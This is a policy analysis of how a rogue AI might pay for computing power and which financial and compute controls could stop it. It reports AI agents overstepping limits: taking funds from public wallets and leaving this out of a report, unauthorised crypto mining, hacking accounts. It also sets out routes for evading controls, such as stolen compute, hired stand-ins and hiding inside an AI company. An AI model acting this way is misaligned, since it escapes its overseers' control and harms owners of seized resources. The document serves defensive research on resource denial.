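A lack of money probably wouldn't stop a rogue AI from surviving, but it could well limit how far it spread. Running one copy of a large model full time costs roughly $240,000 a year at current prices. An AI system could spend much less by running part-time or using machines that somebody else pays for. Running thousands of copies or training a new leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies can supply enough chips.

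A resource is a binding constraint if having more of it would let the AI do more. Suppose a rogue AI has $1 million in a cryptocurrency wallet, but its only host is about to switch it off and no other host will take it. Another million wouldn't help, so hosting is the binding constraint. If ten hosts would take it but it could afford only one, money would be the binding constraint, and freezing half its wallet would seriously hamper the AI.

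### When does an agent pay for itself?

Self-funding agents are AI systems that earn or take enough to pay for their own operation. Qu and colleagues express this as a break-even condition:

*Expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + failed attempts*

Inference is the cost of running the model. Tools are outside services that the agent pays for, and cloud covers rented servers and storage. Transaction fees are charges for moving cryptocurrency. Failed attempts cost money because the agent has paid for the work but has nothing to sell.

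For example, an agent might earn $900 a day and spend $650 on running its model, $60 on tools, $10 on storage, $5 on fees and $100 on failures, leaving $75. If its failures cost twice as much, it would lose $25 a day. Even an agent whose average revenue meets the condition needs savings to get through a bad month.

Qu and colleagues distinguish four levels of independence. An agent reaches level 2 when it controls its own money and breaks even. Below that, somebody else has to pay its bills. At level 2 it still depends on a particular host, or on an account that requires identification, so shutting down the machine can disable it no matter how much money it has. To become more independent, it has to be able to move to a new host when it loses the old one.

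### What the computing power costs

A rogue AI needs a machine that can run it and a copy of its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. A server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes.

An H100 GPU rents for about $2 to $12 an hour, with a market median of about $3.39, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026). At the median price, eight of them cost $27 an hour, $651 a day or $238,000 a year. Amazon charges $47.757 an hour for a reserved eight-GPU server, or about $418,000 a year, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

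Long contracts are cheaper, but their prices have been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, raising the cost of the server from $119,000 to $165,000. Capacity without a contract had sold out for every type of GPU. Even a rogue AI with plenty of money might have struggled to find a server then, as ordinary customers did.

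The table uses the $3.39 price to compare the cost of different goals.

| Goal | Computing power assumed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store a copy without running it | 500 gigabytes of storage at 2 cents a month each | $120 a year |
| Keep one copy running | One eight-GPU server | $238,000 a year |
| Run thousands of copies | 1,000 servers, each running several copies | $238 million a year |
| Train a leading model | 50,000 GPUs for three months | $370 million |

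The training figure is probably low for a leading company in 2026, and it leaves out the experiments before the final run. The estimate for running one copy may be too high, because an agent doesn't need the server all day. If it rented the server for one hour a day, it would spend about $10,000 a year. It could also use a smaller model that fits on a single GPU.

Many criminals make enough to keep one copy of an AI running. The Dutch ecstasy seller who earned $11,800 a week on Agora could have rented two and a half servers. MaxiDed, the bulletproof host, had $280,000 left after paying its suppliers for seven years, enough to rent one server for 14 months. Only the largest thefts would pay for the bigger goals. When North Korea robbed Binance in October 2026, it kept $2.4 billion in assets that nobody could freeze, enough to rent about 10,000 servers for a year.

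But thieves can't always spend what they steal. The thief who took $62.5 million from the game Munchables cashed out $6,220, which would have paid for one server for less than ten days.

### Could it earn a living honestly?

The best evidence on what AI systems could earn from legal work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on real freelance jobs. Freelancers supplied 240 projects they had already completed, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The projects were worth $143,991 in total, with a median of $200. The agents got the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted the result.

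In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the top score was 16.1% (Import AI, 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Anthropic's Fable 5 and gives 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Newer models have come out since, so the best agents can probably do more now.

Freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, so they earned about $21 an hour, but the server costs $27 an hour. An AI that worked at a freelancer's speed on one project at a time would lose money even if clients accepted all its work. The table shows how many freelancers' worth of work it would have to attempt, day and night, to break even at each success rate.

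| Agent | Projects completed | Freelancers' worth of work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 16 |
| Fable 5 | 16.1% | 8 |

This assumes that the projects an agent completes pay the average price, and it uses the H100 server as a stand-in because the companies that own these models run them on their own hardware. Even so, the improvement is large. One server can work on many tasks at once, so it could plausibly do the work of eight freelancers.

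Finding the clients would be harder. At Fable 5's success rate, an agent would need about 400 accepted projects a year to pay for one server, and would fail on roughly 2,100 others. Few freelancers with that record would keep their customers. An agent could fail less often by taking only the kinds of work it is good at, but paying for 1,000 servers would still require about 400,000 accepted projects a year, or more than 1,000 a day.

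The index may understate what AI systems can earn, because it excludes some kinds of programming, and software is one of their strengths. It may also overstate their earning potential, because it leaves out projects that require dealing with people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

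Competition is probably a bigger problem for a self-funding agent. Once an AI can do a $200 project, the client can ask an ordinary AI service to do it for a few dollars. The price then falls towards the cost of running the model, and a rogue AI that has to hide and keep moving will have higher costs than a legitimate company. Better models would therefore let it do more work, but wouldn't necessarily help it make a profit.

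### Agents with wallets

Some AI agents already hold cryptocurrency, but most of their money has come from speculators, not from work or skilful trading. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, studied projects that advertise AI agents as investors. All three work for cryptocurrency investors or developers, and one also belongs to IC3, an academic group that studies cryptocurrency.

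The researchers started with 1,900 projects labelled as AI and picked ten that represented different kinds of investment agent. Only three actively traded pooled funds. Five gave advice or simulated trades, and the other two put money into passive investments. Four projects had public wallet addresses, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI or a person had initiated the transactions.

The ten projects aren't a representative sample, and the data end in November 2025. But the researchers' employers would benefit if such agents did well, which makes the poor results more credible. The developers of ElizaOS, one of the two main systems for building these agents, told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The study also cites a four-month test in which most AI agents did no better than an investor who bought the shares in the Dow Jones index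 and kept them.

The projects were much better at attracting money. Many sold their own tokens, whose combined value rose above $3 billion. Yu and colleagues found that the 11 agent treasuries they examined still had paper gains of more than $30 million, while the people who bought the tokens had lost $191.7 million overall. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks. A rogue AI might raise money in the same way, but a boom in one kind of token would not provide a steady income. At the end of November 2025, the best-known trading agent, Eliza, managed about $139,000, enough to pay for one server for seven months.

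Spore.fun, launched in 2024, comes closer to a test of whether AI agents can run businesses. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, describes it as a system in which agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, sell tokens to pay for their running costs, and create successor agents. Some survived and others died out. The survivors show that agents can raise money for a while, but people built the system and chose to buy the tokens, so it provides little evidence about an agent that nobody wants to support.

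Ordinary financial companies are also giving agents access to money. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), the American broker Robinhood reported in July 2026 that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for AI agents to trade with, and that these held more than $100 million. That is about $1,000 per account, which would pay for one server for a day and a half. Robinhood didn't report how many of the accounts were active or profitable. The money belongs to the customers, so an agent would have to misuse it to pay for its own survival, and the customer could complain.

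### Taking money without permission

AI agents have begun to take resources that nobody offered them, though so far the sums have been trivial. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. The model needed Sepolia's test currency to pay the network's fees, but it had none and couldn't get any for free. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model then checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases (lists of words that give control of a wallet) were public. It paid the fees from one that held enough test currency and didn't mention this in its final report.

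The money had no market value. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that the model considered whether using the money was ethical and decided it was, because the funds were worthless and effectively abandoned. The incident therefore isn't evidence that AI agents can rob a well-protected wallet. On the real Ethereum network, a wallet with a public recovery phrase would probably be empty already, because anyone could take its funds.

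The incident is better evidence about what an agent will do when it runs short of money. The model was trying to finish a coding task, not to escape or survive, and lack of money was an obstacle. OpenAI discovered the spending three months later, in an audit of earlier runs.

Another agent tried to make money from its developers' computers. Cryptocurrency miners use computing power to help maintain a blockchain and receive new coins in return. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an agent called ROME, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without instruction or authorisation, which set off internal security alarms. Mining makes sense only for an agent that has more computing power than it needs, or that doesn't pay for it. A rogue AI struggling to rent one server would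 do better to use that server for its own work than for mining.

### Computing power that somebody else pays for

An agent doesn't need revenue if it has no costs. If it uses a stranger's machine, as human criminals already do, the owner pays for inference and cloud computing, so the agent doesn't have to earn enough to cover them.

In March 2026 attackers stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. An API key lets a program use an online service on the account holder's behalf. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the attackers used model credits worth about $600,000 at commercial prices over three weeks. That would pay for 44 of the eight-GPU servers over the same period. A developer had given METR the credits, so METR didn't lose $600,000 of its own. METR had no way to cap spending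 on the key, and its researchers use models so heavily that the attackers' use was hard to distinguish from their work.

The attackers were people, and METR's initial check found no evidence that the agents it was testing had hacked anyone. But a program can use a stolen key as easily as a person can. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, in an incident that involved four accounts on four services. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found a small number of cases of its models using exposed credentials on other public services.

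Criminals have also built an AI agent that looks for computing power by itself. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes the agent, which the security company Symantec captured that summer. It searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan its attacks. Its instructions let it take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing passwords and installing mining software. Using other people's models saves the operators money, keeps them anonymous and avoids the risk of an AI company closing their account.

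Symantec caught the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy didn't run the agent's tools, so the report shows what the agent's makers designed it to do, but not how often it succeeds. The agent also worked for people, who presumably kept any profits, but a rogue AI could copy the approach and would then need much less money than the cost table suggests.

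A stolen key to a company's AI service only gives access to that company's model, so a rogue AI couldn't use it to run a copy of itself. It would need to control a machine with enough GPUs to do that. Researchers have studied AI software that copies itself from one computer to another, an ability that could let an agent replace machines it loses.

### What else could hold it back?

Money is one of several possible constraints on a rogue AI, and how much each one matters depends on the AI's goal. The ratings in the table are judgements, because nobody has measured these constraints in a real rogue AI.

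| Possible constraint | Keeping one copy running | Running thousands | Training a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Getting the weights | Strong for private models, absent for downloadable ones | Same | Absent, since training makes new weights |
| Identity | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Reliability | Strong | Moderate, since copies can replace each other | Strong |
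| Large linked clusters | Absent | Absent | Strong |
| Avoiding notice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

#### The weights and the host

Most AI agents send requests to a model on a company's servers and don't have their own copy of its weights. If the company cuts an agent off, the agent can't use the money in its wallet to replace the model. An agent built on an open-weight model avoids this problem because anyone can download the weights. An agent built on a company's private model would have to steal the weights to run without the company.

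An AI agent that has its own weights still needs a host, and the host's operators can shut the agent down even if it has a wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by IC3 researchers, makes this point and distinguishes an agent's ability to decide what to do from its ability to keep running when someone wants to stop it. A wallet provides neither ability and only lets the agent pay without a person approving each transaction, which banks' software can also do.

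Developers can put the secret key to an agent's wallet in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that this helps make the agent independent, since not even the person who launched it can take its key. This protects the agent's money, but the owner can still switch off the machine running the agent.

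The survey's objection is weaker against the kind of agent that worries Qu and colleagues. Money would matter to that agent because it could pay for new hosts as it lost old ones.

#### A name to trade under

Xu notes that current agents have no independent legal identity and can't receive payments directly. The freelancers who supplied projects for the Remote Labor Index had verified accounts and had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. An agent would start without a name or a reputation. Even if it earned as much as those freelancers had on Upwork, an average total of $23,364, the money would pay for about five weeks of one server.

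A person could lend the agent their name, as straw owners do for criminals, perhaps for a share of the income. An agent with enough money may therefore be able to pay someone to get past identity checks, which makes money more important than it first appears. However, an agent that gets everything by theft doesn't need money or a name.

#### Staying alive without making a fatal mistake

An AI agent that misses a rent payment may lose its only server, whereas a person can usually apologise and pay late. If the agent loses its secret key, it loses its money for good. An agent with a 1% chance each week of making a fatal mistake has a 59% chance of lasting a year. At 5% a week, this falls to 7%.

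We can't tell which of these rates is closer to the truth from Fable 5's failure on five out of six freelance projects, because renting a server and making a payment are much easier than designing a building. But to survive, an agent must do easy things correctly for a very long time, often while people are trying to stop it. Extra money helps it recover from small mistakes, and copies of itself protect it from big ones, unless they all make the same mistake.

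#### Chips wired together

An agent that needs 1,000 servers can rent them one by one, in different places. But to train a leading model, it would normally need a large linked cluster, rented under a negotiated contract. So besides $370 million, the AI would need a front company that could persuade the provider it had a legitimate reason to rent the cluster.

Stealing that much computing power would be harder still. The owner of a cluster worth billions has customers waiting to use it and would quickly notice somebody else's training run, whereas the owner of an unprotected server may not check it for weeks.

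#### Not being noticed

Small thefts can go unnoticed long enough to be useful. The METR theft lasted three weeks. An agent that needed a new stolen account every three weeks would have to steal about 17 a year. If each theft had a 1% chance of exposing the agent, it would have an 84% chance of avoiding exposure for a year. An operation using 1,000 such accounts at a time would need about 17,000 thefts a year and would almost certainly be exposed, although investigators might not find every copy of the agent.

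Earning money honestly also risks exposure, because each new customer is another person who might wonder who they are dealing with. An AI that wants to stay hidden may therefore have to stay small even if it has the money to grow.

A rogue AI might be safest hiding inside the company that made it. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Such agents would already have access to some of the company's chips, and perhaps to an unreleased model. Controls on banks, exchanges and cloud customers wouldn't affect them, because they wouldn't need to buy anything.

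## Which financial and compute controls would work against a rogue AI?

The most useful controls against a rogue AI would probably be token freezes and identity checks on customers who rent large clusters of AI chips. Checks on ordinary accounts would slow it down, and transaction monitoring would probably miss it. None of these controls would do much against an AI that runs on stolen computing power.

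Nobody can jail an AI, so threats of punishment work only on the people who deal with it. But an AI has no legal identity, so it can't open a bank account in its own name or sue a client who refuses to pay. It can, however, work at all hours, run many accounts at once, and hire people to do what it can't, or trick them into it. The table shows how these differences affect each control.

| Control | What it needs | What changes with a rogue AI |
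|---|---|---|
| Account opening | A customer whose identity the firm can check | It has no identity of its own, but can use a false one or a person's |
| Transaction monitoring | Payments that look unusual | It can imitate ordinary payments and spread them over many accounts |
| Token freezes | A known address and a token with an issuer | Very little, because the issuer doesn't need a name |
| Cloud identity checks | Few sellers, all of them careful | Very little for large clusters, but it can rent single servers elsewhere |
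| Chip tracking | A chip in the wrong place | It can use a chip that is in the right place |

### Opening an account

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models could copy themselves without human help. The tests covered getting money and computing power, stealing model weights, copying them to a new machine and keeping the copy running. The five models tested could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass KYC checks or to set up copies that would last. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task.

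Those models are now long out of date. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported that two newer models succeeded on more than 60% of its self-replication tests. That overall score doesn't show how much better the newer models were at passing identity checks, and a controlled test has no bank staff looking for fraud.

Criminals have used AI to get past real checks. In FATF's 2025 *Horizon Scan*, one country reported that criminals had opened bank accounts using faked images and identities that combined several people's details. Banks are using AI too. One bank asked a company it suspected for photographs of its premises, and the bank's software detected that they resembled a forgery from an earlier customer. An AI that opened hundreds of accounts might leave many such resemblances.

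An AI doesn't need to open an account if somebody lends it one. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from an American law firm, US law presumes that a consumer who gave an agent their login details authorised its transfers, even those that went beyond what the consumer wanted. This makes a person responsible for the agent's payments, but it also gives the bank less reason to find out who or what is using the account, at least until the customer withdraws permission.

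### Hiring a person

RentAHuman.ai, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands and other jobs. According to Heise's *Rent a human*, more than 500,000 people have signed up by the site's own count, but some of the tasks are nonsense and humans write some of the requests.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on one site on a single day. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software, though some may have come from people, who can use those channels too. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some of the tasks involved fraud, and four involved workers lending their identity or standing in for someone. The site labelled all 99 posters as human, so workers couldn't tell who or what was employing them.

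The tasks drew 50,953 applications for 12,049 places, but apparently only 295 places were filled. The study describes 295 as the number of tasks at least partly filled, but its other figures make sense only if 295 is the number of places. Willing people are therefore easy to find, but there is little sign that AI agents already employ many of them.

Hiring a person also creates risks for the AI. Police can identify, question or arrest the stand-in. The account legally belongs to the stand-in, who could keep the money. An AI might prevent this by paying the stand-in a regular share of its income, much as steady fees keep hawala agents honest.

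Marketplaces could screen for the worst tasks cheaply. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, only one of them wrongly. But they wrote the rules after reading the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

### Watching payments

Transaction monitoring has a poor record against human criminals, and an AI would probably be harder to spot. FATF warns that launderers could train software to imitate ordinary customers' payments. It also describes AI agents that recruit account holders and move money through hundreds of their accounts in small amounts. FATF based some of its scenarios on real cases but didn't measure how often any of this happens.

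Running many accounts can also expose an AI. FATF lists warning signs such as several customers using the same device, or money leaving an account as soon as it arrives. An AI controlling 200 accounts from a few machines would have to keep avoiding these signs on every account.

Payment records would be more useful once investigators had found one of the AI's accounts. Such records have helped to find people in terrorism cases, and each payment a rogue AI made to rent a server could lead investigators to a company that can switch that server off.

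### Freezing tokens

Token freezes carry over best to a rogue AI because they act on an address, regardless of who or what controls it. By August 2025, Tether had frozen about $1.41 billion of its tokens on Ethereum and Circle had frozen $108 million, according to *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026). The issuers themselves initiated over 94% of the freezes. Of the 2,113 addresses the researchers studied most closely, they could link only 41 to the US sanctions list.

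The issuer still has to learn quickly which address to freeze. Some of the wallets were already empty when the freeze came. New York prosecutors complained that Circle refuses to freeze tokens without a court order, according to ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*. Getting a court order takes far longer than a transfer, which can take seconds. However, Circle can move fast in some cases. It froze $823 million within 40 minutes of the main theft from Binance.

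But if a rogue AI earned its money from satisfied clients, nobody would report a theft. It could also keep its savings in bitcoin, which has no issuer that could freeze them.

### Renting and tracking chips

Identity checks on cloud customers would hinder a rogue AI much as they would a human criminal. They could make it hard to rent a large cluster, but probably wouldn't make it hard to rent a single server.

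Chip tracking is meant to catch smuggled chips. It wouldn't detect a rogue AI renting a server in Virginia, because the chip would be where it should be and a location check doesn't reveal what a chip is running.

More ambitious proposals would control what chips do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes designs that count a chip's calculations, including one in which a second processor in a tamper-proof case monitors all the data going in and out. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence. It also argues that training a model on scattered machines takes more chips than training it in one place, so a register covering most chips would be hard to evade.

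That argument is much weaker for an AI that is only trying to keep running. Eight chips are a tiny part of the world's supply, and counting their calculations doesn't show whose model is running on them. A register would be more useful for removing a rogue AI. If investigators knew which chip it was using, they could find the owner and ask them to switch the chip off.

### "Know your agent"

Several proposals would apply know-your-customer (KYC) rules to AI agents by tying each agent to a responsible person, limiting what it can spend and letting somebody revoke its permission. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the tie to a number plate, which links a car to a driver.

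The fullest version comes from Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people own and AI agents run. Suppose a shopkeeper wants an agent to buy stock:

1. The shopkeeper registers an A-corp and proves their own identity.
2. The registry records the agent's public key, which lets anyone check its digital signature, and the agent's limits. For example, it may spend up to $10,000 until the end of the year.
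3. The agent signs each order, and the seller's software checks the signature and limits against the registry in a fraction of a second.
4. If the agent misbehaves, the shopkeeper cancels its key. Its later orders then fail the check.

The seller learns that the order comes from a valid A-corp, but doesn't normally learn who owns it. Investigators can get the owner's name if they need it.

Other proposals share some of these features. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026), a draft technical standard, would set an agent's spending limit partly by its past behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes traceable identity among ten principles for managing AI agents. It favours credentials that allow only certain actions, expire and can't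 be transferred to another agent.

These controls are harder to enforce when an agent can be copied. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that many copies of an agent can run at once, and that a credential can't guarantee there is only one unless it is tied to specific hardware. If 100 copies share a key with a $10,000 limit, they could together spend far more than that unless the registry adds up their spending.

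#### Who would register?

A shopkeeper would register an AI agent so that sellers trust it, but an escaped AI has no owner to register it and has strong reasons to avoid being traced. Registration schemes therefore apply first to agents with legitimate owners, and they restrain a rogue AI only if sellers refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect sellers to do this voluntarily. Some sellers prefer anonymous customers, others would rather not ask, and an agent can present false credentials. Accident victims can't choose which agent harms them. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require checks and penalize sellers who skip them, possibly by making them share liability for the harm.

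They argue that an AI which copied itself outside this system would be "effectively unbanked". It would struggle to buy computing power, because a seller gets legal protection only by dealing with an A-corp. The lack of legal protection should deter ordinary cloud companies, but is less likely to deter a bulletproof host, which can ask for payment in advance.

A bigger problem is that an AI can pretend to be a person. The proposal adds no new checks for people buying on their own behalf, so a seller would need a way to tell them from agents. Chan and colleagues note that existing tests for this tend to be unreliable. For computing power, the simplest answer is to require every large customer to be an identified person, an identified company or a registered agent.

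A certificate is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. The study found that certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A registry with weak checks could likewise attract the least trustworthy agents.

### The race between copying and removal

Qu and colleagues worry about an AI that can create copies faster than anyone takes them down. An invented example shows how money affects that race. If each copy spends everything it has left after its own costs on new copies, then:

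*Weekly growth = (weekly surplus per copy ÷ cost of a new copy) − share of copies removed each week*

Suppose each copy has a surplus of $1,000 a week and a new copy costs $4,000. Each copy can then pay for at most 0.25 new ones a week. If people remove 20% of copies a week, the population grows by 5% a week and doubles in about 14 weeks. The table shows what happens if one number changes.

| Change | New copies per copy per week | Removed per week | Result |
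|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 | Doubles in about 14 weeks |
| Usable surplus halves to $500 | 0.125 | 0.20 | Halves in about 9 weeks |
| Removal rises to 30% | 0.25 | 0.30 | Halves in about 14 weeks |
| Surplus is $10,000, then halves | 1.25 | 0.20 | Still doubles in less than a week |
| Each copy takes over a new machine every two weeks | 0.50 | 0.20 | Doubles in less than 3 weeks |

In the original example, the population shrinks if controls push a copy's surplus below $800 a week, so they don't have to take half of it. A laundering fee could be enough on its own. At the H100 prices in the previous section, an eight-GPU server costs about $4,600 a week, so a copy with $1,000 left over must earn about $5,600. If a broker took 10% of those earnings, the surplus would fall to about $440. A drug dealer can absorb the same fee because drugs have a much higher profit margin. But the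 AI would avoid the fee if its host accepted the same cryptocurrency that its clients paid in.

Financial controls matter less if the AI is very profitable, as the fourth row shows. They may not matter at all if it uses stolen machines, because copies can then spread without spending anything. In the last row, emptying every wallet would change nothing. People would instead have to find and remove more than half of the copies each week, or secure their machines so the AI found fewer to take over.

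Real populations wouldn't behave this neatly. Copies might compete for the same clients and earn less as their numbers grew. Investigators who found one copy might learn how to find the rest, or a large cloud company might remove hundreds at once. But the AI might run its copies on hosts that ignore complaints, which would lower the removal rate.

### The cost to everyone else

Tying agents to people would make it harder to act anonymously online. Chan and colleagues warn that this could discourage whistleblowers and put people at risk if someone published their identities. The A-corp registry would reduce these risks by keeping owners' names from sellers, but it would still hold records that hackers or governments could misuse.

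Checks also favour big companies. A large cloud company can afford staff to check its customers, while a small one might turn away every agent it doesn't recognise, just as banks have dropped whole groups of customers. Arbel and colleagues propose a lighter version covering only high-risk areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. It would be sensible to add large purchases of computing power to that list.

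Their proposal also has a drawback for resource denial, because it would let AI agents hold property through A-corps. They see this as a way to control agents, since a court could confiscate the property and each new copy would use up some of it. But an A-corp run by a badly behaved AI could build up savings legally before anyone noticed a problem. A cap on its holdings would reduce that risk, but would also restrict honest businesses somewhat.

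### Acting before an AI has savings or allies

Financial controls would work best early, before a rogue AI has built up savings. An AI with no savings can copy itself only as fast as its surplus income allows. In the example, an AI with $1 million could pay for 250 copies immediately, and halving its income would come too late to stop them. By the time it had saved that much, it might also have allies, since hosts, stand-ins and anyone else it paid would have a reason to protect it.

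Better models will make some controls harder to introduce. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that because agents struggled with websites built for people, services could attract them to separate channels where they would be easier to monitor. That incentive disappears as agents get better at using ordinary websites. Companies also can't take back models whose weights have been downloaded, and according to Casper and colleagues, models with downloadable weights are only 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones.

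A government that required agent registries now might impose a poor design on millions of honest users. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that such schemes were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would be effective or practical.

Some measures could start before a registry exists. AI companies could put spending caps on API keys, which might have stopped the theft from METR long before it reached $600,000. Stablecoin issuers and police could agree in advance what evidence justifies an emergency freeze and how the owner can appeal. Cloud companies could identify the few customers who rent thousands of linked chips. All of these measures would also help against human criminals, so they would be worth having even if no AI ever escaped.
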